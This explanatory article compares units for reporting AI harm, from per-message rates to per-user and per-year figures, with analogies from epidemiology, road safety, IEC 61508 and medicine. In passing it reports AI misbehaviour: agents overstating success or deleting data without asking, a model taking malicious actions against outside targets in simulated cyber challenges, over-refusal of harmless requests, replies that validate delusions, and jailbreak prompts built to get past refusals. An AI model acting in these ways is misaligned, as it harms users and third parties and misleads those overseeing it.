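# How to report the risk of harm from AI systems: per interaction, per user or per year

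## What does a figure for AI harm count, and what is it divided by?

Developers, researchers and regulators can state the risk of harm from an AI system in several units. They can give the share of interactions (one user message and the system's reply) in which something goes wrong, the share of users who encounter a problem in a week, the risk to one person over a year of use, or the number of cases expected across a whole society in a year. The same events may look negligible in one unit and alarming in another. Epidemiologists and medical device makers faced this problem long before chatbots existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

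### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published by OpenAI on 27 October 2025, estimated that possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania appear in around 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages.

OpenAI gave no headcounts, but two other published numbers supply them. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, a figure that Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, traces to OpenAI's chief executive. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, counted 18 billion messages a week. Multiplication then gives roughly 560,000 people and 1.8 million messages a week, the same totals as in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges*.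 OpenAI also gave percentages for suicide and for emotional reliance on the chatbot:

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | People (approx.) | Share of messages | Messages a week (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicide. Users: explicit indicators of potential planning or intent. Messages: explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
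| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

The message counts are rough. The figure of 18 billion messages a week is from July 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. If October's 800 million users wrote as much on average, the weekly total was closer to 21 billion. Rounding adds more uncertainty, because a share that rounds to 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, which is 0.9 to 2.7 million of 18 billion messages. OpenAI also warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its methods and its users' behaviour change.

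The two percentages in the suicide row count different things, so dividing 9 million messages by 1.2 million people does not show how many such messages a suicidal user sends in a week. The user figure covers only people who gave explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit hints of suicidal thoughts. Somebody who only hints once at not wanting to go on adds to the message count but not to the user count. The psychosis row uses the same wording for users and messages, so its average of about three messages per person is at least meaningful.

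Adding up the column of people does not work either, because, as OpenAI noted, some users show more than one kind of sign. Gizmodo added the figures and reported "nearly three million". The number of distinct people could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, to 2.96 million, if they do not overlap at all.

All six percentages measure distress that users show in what they write. They don't count injuries or bad replies by ChatGPT.

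### Event, exposure, period and population

A risk figure divides the number of events by an amount of exposure, meaning the opportunity for those events to happen. It also applies to a particular period and population, which writers can easily leave out.

The suicide row shows how much a figure depends on the definition of the event. The definition also has to specify what counts as *one* event. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to harm. Under that wording, a month of conversations ending in one injury can be a single incident, even if it included hundreds of messages. Anyone who counts by reading one message at a time will also miss some events. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look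 ordinary alone and become worrying only next to something the user wrote earlier, perhaps in a separate conversation.

There is usually more than one honest way to measure exposure. OpenAI divided by all messages, including those about recipes and e-mail drafts as well as personal troubles. Chatterji and colleagues classed only 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. If every message with signs of psychosis or mania fell into that category, the rate within it would be about one message in 190, against one in 10,000 overall. Some of these messages surely fall outside the category, so one in 190 is an upper bound.

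*Measuring Disease Occurrence and Causal Effects* (Rothman, 2002) shows why a risk needs a stated period, using the example of a newspaper report that 60-year-old women have a 2% risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. The statement has no meaning without a period, because 2% cannot be their risk for the next day, would be high even for a year, and is well below their risk over the rest of their lives. OpenAI's user percentages are weekly. If the same users were followed for a month, the share who had shown a sign at least once could only grow. The share of messages does not depend on the period in this way, and stays the same as long as people's behavior does not change.

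The population a figure covers is easy to overlook because it is often described only in the methods section. When Chatterji and colleagues classified messages by topic, they left out users who gave their age as under 18, people who had opted out of model training, logged-out users and deleted conversations. Those exclusions protect privacy and matter little in a study of how people use ChatGPT for work. They would be serious in a study of self-harm, since teenagers and people who delete a painful conversation are among the most important to include. OpenAI did not state whether its October percentages have similar exclusions. A figure per user also leaves out victims who never used the system, although AAMI's *Medical devices* (2019), the American edition of the risk-management standard ISO 14971, includes injury to "other persons" among the risks a manufacturer must manage.

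### Four links between a conversation and a harm

OpenAI's percentages belong to the beginning of a chain:

1. A risky situation: a user in crisis writes to the system.
2. An undesired response: the system gives a reply that breaks the developer's or evaluator's rules, whether or not anyone is hurt.
3. A realised harm: a person actually suffers an injury, loss or other damage.
4. A harm that would not have happened without the system.

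Each link needs its own count. Device engineers insist on this because their standard treats risk as a combination of the probability of *harm* and its severity, and the probability of a malfunction is something else. A guest column in Outsourced Pharma (2021) describes the mix-up as a common mistake. In its example a patient's glucose monitor malfunctions, and the malfunction is only a trigger, not yet the hazardous situation. A later column in Outsourced Pharma (2021) adds that harm can occur only once a person meets a hazard in such a situation. The Johner Institute, which writes on medical-device regulation, comes closest to the case of a chatbot. Wrong information on a display cannot hurt anyone directly, it points out, and is one element in a chain of causes. A chatbot's reply is also information, and somebody has to act on it or be affected by it. (An AI agent that runs commands or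 moves money can do damage more directly.)

OpenAI estimated that a model update had reduced the rate of undesired replies, meaning those that fall short of its rules, in production traffic (real use of the released system). The reduction was 65% for mental health and for suicide, and about 80% for emotional reliance. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so the number of undesired replies cannot be calculated from these percentages. With a hypothetical starting rate of 10%, a 65% cut would reduce the weekly number of undesired replies to those 1.8 million psychosis-related messages from 180,000 to 63,000, while with a starting rate of 1%, the same cut would reduce it from 18,000 to 6,300.

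OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) does give absolute rates. On a test set about delusions, psychosis and mania, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% for the August version of the model to 92.6% for the October version. Multiplying the remaining 7.4% by 1.8 million would be a mistake, because OpenAI built the set around cases that its models were handling badly and states that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. The follow-up of May 2026 again reports relative gains on hard cases, such as a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but gives no new figure for users or messages. Whether a reply is undesired is also open to dispute, since the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

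The OECD definitions help at the third link. Perset and Aranda use "incident" only for actual harm, including psychological harm, and call near misses "hazards". By these definitions, a bad reply that hurts nobody is at most a hazard, and a message from a distressed user that gets a good reply is not an incident. But their causal test is loose, requiring only that the system "directly or indirectly leads to" the harm, so it doesn't establish how much of the harm would have happened anyway.

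Message counts do not show whether the system changed the outcome, which is the question at the fourth link. Distress exists in every society, as OpenAI points out, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are distressed whatever the product does. Gizmodo mentions the wrongful-death suit brought by the parents of a 16-year-old who, according to the suit, had sought advice from ChatGPT on a method before taking his own life. Nobody can observe whether he would have lived without the chatbot. A chatbot's reply may also prevent a death by leading someone to call a crisis line, but a count of undesired responses will not include it.

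Written as a product, the chain is:

harms caused = risky situations × P(undesired response, given the situation) × P(harm, given the response) × P(no harm without the system, given the harm)

In another invented example, 2% of 1,000,000 risky messages get an undesired response, which is 20,000 responses. One in 1,000 of those leads to harm, giving 20 harms, and a quarter of these, or 5, would not have happened otherwise. The first figure is 200,000 times the last, and a careless headline writer could call either one "the risk". The calculation also leaves out harm from replies that met every rule, which can happen because the rules themselves may be wrong.

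### Prevalence, incidence, rates and totals

*Summary of Epidemiologic Measures of Occurrence* (Ricchetti-Masterson, Lopes and Yeatts, 2013) defines prevalence as the share of a population that has a condition at a given point or during a given period. Incidence counts new cases. OpenAI's user percentages are prevalences over one week, so they don't show how many cases are new. If 7 of 10,000 users show signs of psychosis in any given week, the weekly prevalence is 0.07% whether they are the same 7 people all year or a different 7 each week. The second case would add up to 364 people by the end of the year.

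What separates the two cases is how long an episode lasts. When conditions are stable, Rothman gives the relation as

P / (1 − P) = I × D

where P is prevalence at a point in time, I is the incidence rate and D the average duration. A common cold can have high incidence and low prevalence because people get over it quickly. Prevalence is therefore good for planning. Rothman's example is the number of people with kidney failure, which tells a health service how many dialysis places it needs, and a developer could use weekly prevalence in the same way to plan its links to crisis lines. It is a poor guide to causes. If OpenAI's 0.07% rose next year, the reason might be new cases, longer episodes, or people already in distress turning to ChatGPT more often.

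A second distinction is between events per user-year and the share of users affected. Epidemiologists add up the time each person spends under observation, so two people who each use a system for six months together contribute one user-year. Dividing the number of events by the total user-years gives a rate that can exceed one. Rothman's example has 47 cases in 158 person-months, or 3.57 per person-year, which does not mean that 357% of people fell ill. The share of users affected counts each person once, however many events they experience, and cannot exceed 100%.

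The same number of events per user-year can correspond to very different shares of users affected. Suppose that 100 people use a chatbot for a year and receive 60 undesired responses in total (invented numbers). The rate is 0.6 events per user-year whether 60 people got one each or 2 people got 30 each. But the share of users affected is 60% in the first case and 2% in the second, and those 2 people may be in far more danger than any of the 60.

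Individual risk is the risk one user faces, and collective risk is the total across all users. If the yearly risk is one in a million (also an invented figure), no single user has much reason to worry, but 800 of 800 million users would be harmed every year. Arise TV quoted Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, calling the 0.07% "quite significant" at population scale. The individual figure is an average over a group, because, as Rothman notes, measuring risk in a single person is usually pointless when the person either gets the disease or does not. For a user with a history of psychosis, the average over all ChatGPT users is probably a poor estimate of their own risk.

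When usage grows, collective risk can rise even if the rate per interaction falls. Chatterji and colleagues counted 451 million ChatGPT messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a day in June 2025, almost six times as many. If OpenAI had cut the rate of some undesired response per message by 80% over that year, users would still have received about 17% more of those responses a day at the end than at the start.

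## In which units do AI developers report harm now?

Developers usually report harm in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and safeguards. The usual unit is the pass rate, the share of test prompts that get an acceptable reply. Figures from production traffic are rarer, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reported them per 100,000 turns, per conversation and per weekly user.

### Pass rates on test prompts

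One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get past a model's refusals. Astra refused 97.3% of the prompts in the high-risk biology set, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly, and the comparison favors Astra. OpenAI notes that the older models' results don't represent real traffic, so the 5.8% figure doesn't mean that in everyday use Sol assisted nearly everyone who asked for help with dangerous biology.

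Anthropic's basic test sends the model a single request that violates Anthropic's usage policy and checks the reply. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of such requests, all of them in English. In July 2026, it described the rate for Claude Opus 5 as high, and the model's results on these and related evaluations as comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.8. When nearly every model passes nearly every prompt, a test can no longer show which models are better. OpenAI gives this as its reason for building harder test sets, and Anthropic included experimental higher-difficulty evaluations in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

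A model that refused everything would pass all of these tests, so both companies also measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. OpenAI warns that some high scores for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the Astra family, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse.

Scores from different cards are hard to compare. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the appendix to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a harmless-response rate of 97.84%, about 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic added a category on illegal and controlled substances and regrouped some other categories between the two cards, so the lower score may mean that the model is slightly worse or that the test is slightly harder.

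The wording of a prompt can also change a rate substantially. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. According to OpenAI's card, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out.

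These tests also often leave out part of the product. OpenAI runs its hard prompts without the additional safeguards it uses in production, and Anthropic runs its evaluations on suicide and self-harm without Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model normally receives. This is a sensible way to study a model, but people normally use the model with those safeguards and instructions in place.

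### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 model complied with the company's rules in 91% of challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version, and in 92% of challenging conversations about mental health. Each test used more than 1,000 conversations, which OpenAI had again chosen because the model was likely to fail in them. The remaining 9% in the suicide and self-harm test is therefore not the share of suicidal users who get a bad reply in ordinary use.

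The reason is easiest to see if one writes the rate in ordinary use as a sum over all the kinds of turn that users produce:

undesired responses per turn = Σ (share of turns of that kind × failure rate on that kind)

A test on hard prompts estimates how often a model fails on that kind of prompt. It doesn't measure how common those prompts are in real traffic, or how often the model fails on other prompts. Suppose that hard prompts make up 1 in 10,000 turns and that a model fails on 1% of them (invented numbers). They then produce 0.1 undesired responses per 100,000 turns. If the model also fails on 1 in 100,000 of the other turns, the total is about 1.1 per 100,000, and more than 90% of the failures come from prompts outside the test.

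Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published real figures of both kinds for four of OpenAI's models. (Their main subject is a method of forecasting production rates, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces.) They took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and had an automated grader label the last reply in each. These are some of the results, next to the failure rates on OpenAI's hard prompts:

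| Models | Category | Failures on hard prompts | Undesired responses per 100,000 production turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | Violent wrongdoing | 1.8% → 4.1% | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% | 53.0 → 88.7 |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | Self-harm | 4.7% → 1.3% | 5.0 → 3.7 |

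GPT-5.4 had a perfect score on non-violent wrongdoing but produced 11.4 undesired responses of that type per 100,000 turns. On violent wrongdoing and sexual content, the failure rate on the test and the production rate moved in opposite directions. The table includes some of the worst mismatches, though, and the hard prompts gave the right direction of change in 16 of all 27 comparisons. Three of the 11 misses were on extremism, where none of the four models failed any of the hard prompts.

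No fixed factor converts one column into the other. For GPT-5.4, the failure rate on hard prompts was about 350 times the production rate for self-harm, but only about 60 times for sexual content. Williams and colleagues used the three earlier models to fit a separate conversion for each category. The conversion worked well for self-harm, predicting 4.5 undesired responses per 100,000 turns when the actual rate was 3.7. For non-violent wrongdoing, it predicted 0.7 when the actual rate was 11.4. Scores on hard prompts therefore give some indirect information about ordinary use, but nobody can read the production rate directly from them.

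### What a rate per 100,000 turns leaves out

Production rates also omit some conversations. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and business and programming customers. The 3.7 figure therefore doesn't count someone who switches to a Temporary Chat before writing about suicide.

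The rate also depends as much on the users as on the model. In the typical category, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Changes that OpenAI made to the system prompt during that time may explain some of this variation. A fall in the rate after a release therefore doesn't show that the new model caused it.

A rate over all turns also can't show how often a person in crisis gets a bad reply. Dividing the 3.7 by the 50 messages per 100,000 in which OpenAI had found signs of suicidal thoughts in October 2025 is not a sound way to estimate this. The result, about 7%, would combine rates from different models, months and slices of traffic, and a reply can break the self-harm rules even if the message before it had no suicidal signs. A sound estimate would require grading the replies to a random sample of risky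 messages. OpenAI presumably has a similar measure, since it reported a 65% fall.

### Shares of conversations

Some harms are hard to see in a single reply. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, therefore rated whole conversations, 1.5 million of them, which consumers had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They were looking for "disempowerment", by which they mean that a user comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript seldom shows what somebody truly values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, in three forms:

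- Reality distortion is mild if the system lets a minor factual error pass, moderate if it validates questionable beliefs, and severe if it confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information.
- Value judgement distortion runs from occasionally asking for the system's opinion on values to systematically handing moral judgement over to it.
- Action distortion runs from asking for advice on small decisions to handing over many decisions in different areas of life.

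Language models did the work in two steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from none to severe. It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely, including the user's vulnerability.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 conversation in 300 had signs of severe vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues applied these shares to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and estimated that 76,000 of them would have severe reality distortion potential.

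They also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written for them. They found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and for action distortion in 0.018%. These figures are closer to realised harm than anything in a system card, but they are probably too low because people who regret following a chatbot's advice have little reason to report it to the chatbot.

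The narrow error bars understate the uncertainty in the ratings. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A "moderate" rating counts as agreeing with a "severe" one by this measure, and the headline figures depend on the distinction between the two. The screening step also missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating.

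The average also combines topics with very different rates. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. If more programmers signed up, the overall share would fall even if the rate within each topic stayed the same.

Conversations also vary in length, but each counts once. One group of users asked Claude to write their romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges per conversation, and each of these conversations counts the same as one with a single question. User complaints would not be a good substitute for this kind of rating, because in a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average.

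### Tasks, weekly users and user-years

OpenAI counts misbehaviour per task for AI agents, which carry out work instead of just talking. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff in a simulation and had a monitor flag misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, or 0.063% of tasks, compared with 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra's rate at levels 1 and 2, which include overstating success, was 13.62%. Its overall rate is therefore about one in 1,600 tasks if the count starts at level 3, or one in seven if it starts at level 1. OpenAI cautions that these results reflect risk inside the company more than risk in outside use.

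The share of weekly users, such as the 0.15% with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in October 2025, is the only published unit here that counts people. To calculate it, a developer has to link the messages each account sends during a week.

OpenAI's October post and the studies by Williams and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues give no figure per user-year. Another developer may have published one, but these are the most likely places to find it. Privacy is part of the reason. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts, and OpenAI had removed the links to accounts from the data that Williams and colleagues used, so neither team could tell whether ten bad conversations came from ten people or from one. Technical limits are not the only obstacle, though, because OpenAI already connects some conversations for other purposes. Its card for Astra describes a safeguard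 that combines safety signals from several conversations.

| Unit | What it reveals | What it hides | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on test prompts | How a model handles known hard cases before release | How common those cases are, and failures on prompts outside the set | Test prompts and a grader |
| Rate per 100,000 turns | How often undesired responses occur in real use | The failure rate in risky situations, and whether a few users get most of the failures | A large random sample of production turns |
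| Share of conversations | Patterns that develop over many messages | The length of conversations, and repeat conversations by one person | Whole transcripts |
| Share of tasks | What an agent does while working | How long each task is and how many chances it offers for damage | Full records of the agent's actions |
| Share of weekly users | How many people are involved | How often each person is involved, and whether cases are new | Messages linked to accounts for a week |
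| Events per user-year | How many events an average user meets in a year | How unevenly the events fall on users | Linked records over a long period, with the time each person was a user |

### The case for regular transparency reports

The production figures above come from separate publications with different methods, so they can't show whether harm is going up or down. While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI companies should publish regular transparency reports, as social media platforms do. For each category of harmful output, a company would define the category, explain how it detects cases, and report how often they occurred in the period. It would also describe its filters and how it enforces its terms of service, and analyse how well both work. Narayanan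 and Kapoor argue that public scrutiny is more urgent for chatbots than for social media because researchers can see much of what happens on social media but can't see private conversations with a chatbot.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider such reports technically feasible because a company only needs statistics, which it can get from a small sample. That is plausible for common problems, such as wrong answers to legal questions, but too optimistic for rare ones. At GPT-5.4's rate of undesired responses for self-harm, a random sample of 10,000 turns would contain fewer than 0.5 such responses on average. They also suggest having AI pick out the relevant conversations for people to judge. This would help a lot, but any case the AI overlooked would be missing from the statistics.

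Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to object to the cost of hiring experts and covering many languages, to the legal and reputational risk of admitting failures, and to giving competitors data about how people use their products. The legal risk seems the most serious, since a published count of bad replies to suicidal users could end up in a lawsuit. They answer that silence will also damage a company's reputation once people see the value of openness. That depends on customers noticing the silence, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that legislators may have to intervene.

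OpenAI's stated reasons for caution are about measurement. When an event is very rare, a classifier that catches most real cases will also flag many false ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 messages show signs of psychosis, and that a classifier catches 90 of them but also flags 0.1% of the others (invented numbers). It flags about 1,090 messages, of which only 8% are genuine. If an update halves the false alarms, the count drops to about 590, which could be mistaken for a 46% improvement although nothing has changed for users. OpenAI also expects its methods to change, which will make later figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

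These are good reasons to publish error rates with the counts, but weak reasons to withhold the counts. A company can have people check a sample of flagged and unflagged messages, then use the errors they find to correct the total. When it changes a classifier, it can run the old and new versions on the same month of traffic, so that readers can see how much of any change in the count comes from the new classifier. Williams and colleagues propose that developers also publish the rates they expect before a release and the actual rates afterwards, which would let outsiders check how well a developer understands its own product.

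## Which units do other fields use, and why?

Other industries had to choose units for reporting rare harms before AI developers did. Their reasons matter more for AI than the units themselves, because chatbots resemble cars, valves and medicines in some ways but not in others.

### Travel: years, miles, hours and trips

In 2024, 1,602 people died on the roads of Great Britain, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025). TRL (2026), a transport research organisation, gives 1,538 for 2025. A yearly total helps a government decide how much to spend on road safety, but it depends heavily on how much people travel. About twice as many car occupants as motorcyclists died in 2024 (692 against 340), yet the death rate per billion vehicle miles was about 43 times as high for motorcyclists (115.2 against 2.7).

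A rate "per mile" can be per vehicle mile or per passenger mile. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain* (2024) assumes an average of 1.65 people in each car, which would turn 2.7 deaths per billion vehicle miles into about 1.6 per billion passenger miles. It also advises care in comparing modes of transport by the mile, because people make longer trips by car than by bicycle, and suggests rates per hour or per trip as alternatives.

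The choice can reverse a ranking. Mindell, Leslie and Wardlaw (2012), in *Exposure-Based, ‘Like-for-Like’ Assessment of Road Safety by Travel Mode*, found 45 deaths per billion kilometres walked in England in 2007–2009 and 34 per billion kilometres cycled. Multiplying each rate by the average speed, 4.2 km/h on foot and 12.2 km/h by bicycle, gives deaths per hour, and now cycling comes out worse. Planes and ferries change places in the same way in ETSC's *Transport Safety Performance in the EU* (2003), whose figures are old but show the effect well:

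| Comparison | Deaths per billion km | Deaths per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, England | 45 | 0.19 |
| Cycling, England | 34 | 0.41 |
| Flying, EU | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Ferry, EU | 2.5 | 0.08 |

The rate per kilometre is more useful to someone who has to get to an office three kilometres away, and the rate per hour to someone choosing between an hour's walk and an hour's ride. Mindell and colleagues prefer hours for comparing modes of different speeds. Surveys in many countries show that people travel for about an hour a day whatever mode they use, so those who use slower modes mostly travel shorter distances.

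The order changes again when deaths are counted per trip. Mindell and colleagues cite American figures for people aged 15 to 24 of 12.4 deaths per 100 million trips on foot, 21.3 by motor vehicle and 30.9 by bicycle. Walking is the most dangerous of the three per kilometre in England, but the safest per trip in these data because trips on foot are short.

For flying, a rate per boarding makes more sense than a rate per kilometre or per hour. ETSC notes that planes are in much more danger during take-off, climb, descent and landing than when cruising, so a ten-hour flight doesn't carry ten times the risk of a one-hour flight. An airline that switched to longer routes would improve its rate per kilometre without making landings safer. *Flying's never been safer, says MIT study* (2024) reports one death per 13.7 million passenger boardings worldwide in 2018–2022, compared with one per 7.9 million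 in 2008–2017.

These rates all measure only the traveller's own risk. In Britain in 2024, 201 people died in collisions that involved a heavy goods vehicle, but only 17 of them were occupants of one. The occupant rate of one death per billion miles makes lorries look very safe because it leaves out everyone else. Figures per user of an AI system leave out harm to third parties in the same way.

### Waymo's crash rates and their comparison group

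Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crash rates next to a benchmark for human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver:

| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

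Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash reports and mileage data for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city. Waymo also raises the human rate for "any reported injury" to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are not reported to the police. It doesn't adjust the other two rows this way, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer there than they are.

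Rates also have to use the same units to be comparable. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company naturally counts its own crashed vehicles. If it compared that rate with the national rate of 1.9 crashes, a fleet as safe as the average driver would look more than 70% worse. Comparing one chatbot's rate of bad replies per turn with another's rate of bad conversations would be the same mistake.

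Waymo also advises against inverting the rate to miles per crash. An increase from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, but an equal increase from 750,000 to a million cuts it by only a quarter.

Waymo can't adjust the comparison for time of day, because the mileage data are yearly averages. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison doesn't show how Waymo would do against sober, attentive ones. The row for serious injuries is based on only about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark.

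It is also Waymo's own analysis, though the company publishes the data behind it. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's page shows 84% fewer injury crashes there. Both results can be true because a police-reportable crash need not injure anyone and Waymo's data run to mid-2026.

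### Protection that works rarely and protection that works all the time

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep industrial equipment safe. A typical safety function closes a valve when the pressure gets too high, and every occasion on which it has to act is a "demand". If demands come no more than about once a year, engineers state the average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD). If demands come more often, or if the function works continuously, they state the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). The standard sorts both into four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest:

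| Level | PFD (low demand) | PFH (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

In *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, Lundteigen and Rausand explain the two units by what happens after a failure. A valve that seldom has to close can be stuck unnoticed for months, and it does no damage until the pressure rises. Engineers therefore want to know how likely the valve is to be stuck when it does. Railway signals are in constant use, and a dangerous failure can lead straight to an accident, so engineers want to know how often such failures happen.

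For a rarely used function, the two kinds of figure are linked by

hazardous events per year = PFD × demands per year

The more often a safety function has to act, the lower its probability of failure on demand (PFD) must be to keep the accident frequency the same. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, give the example of a valve in a gas flare system. With 2 demands a year, the valve may fail in 1 of 200 demands. With 20 a year, it may fail in only 1 of 2,000, and engineers would have to test it about 36 times a year instead of about 4 to find hidden faults in time. Lundteigen and her colleagues call such frequent testing unrealistic, and it would also wear out the equipment. A limit on failures per hour doesn't change with the number of demands.

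The boundary at one demand a year is partly a convention, but it is also where the two scales roughly agree. A year has 8,760 hours, so a PFD of 10⁻³ with one demand a year gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour. Both numbers lie at the lower edge of level 2. With 20 demands a year, the same PFD would give 20 times as many events, and the scales would no longer agree. Engineers have some choice close to the boundary. The related standard for the process industry, IEC 61511, allows either unit for high-demand functions and, as Lundteigen and colleagues complain, gives no guidance on choosing between them.

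A popular chatbot is far beyond the boundary. OpenAI's October 2025 percentages imply roughly 9 million messages a week with signs of suicidal thoughts, or about 15 a second. A single user may send such a message only once in their life, but the same model has to respond to all of them. The chatbot also resembles the railway signal more than the valve because its safe behaviour is part of its normal work, with the same model writing recipes and replying to people in crisis.

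A separate filter that checks messages is more like the valve, because it steps in only when a message is dangerous. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* describes a demand-mode function as one that has no influence on the equipment until a demand occurs. Such a filter can also have a hidden fault. If an update accidentally switches it off, it will miss every dangerous message until somebody notices.

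Failures per hour are still an awkward unit for the model itself. If traffic doubles, bad replies per hour double too, although the model is no worse. The failure rate per risky message, together with the number of such messages, is more informative, but this rate isn't a PFD in the standard's sense. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that PFD is the average share of time for which a function is unavailable, whereas software can be available and still respond wrongly. A program that is ready again before each new request has a PFD of zero by this definition, even if it gets some requests wrong.

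A developer who finds 1 bad reply in 2,000 risky messages therefore can't claim level 3. The comparison would also mislead in practice, because at 9 million messages a week, even a hypothetical failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the lowest PFD in the table, would mean about 4,700 undesired responses a year.

### Medicines: patients and patient-years

Patient leaflets in the European Union describe side effects by the share of patients who get them. "Common" means between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and "very rare" means fewer than 1 in 10,000. Patients can understand these shares easily, but each one needs a stated period. In a safety trial of the arthritis drug tofacitinib (Ytterberg et al., 2022), 3.4% of patients on the drug had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 2.5% on an older type of drug. The median follow-up was four years, so the 3.4% can't be compared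 directly with a percentage from a six-month trial.

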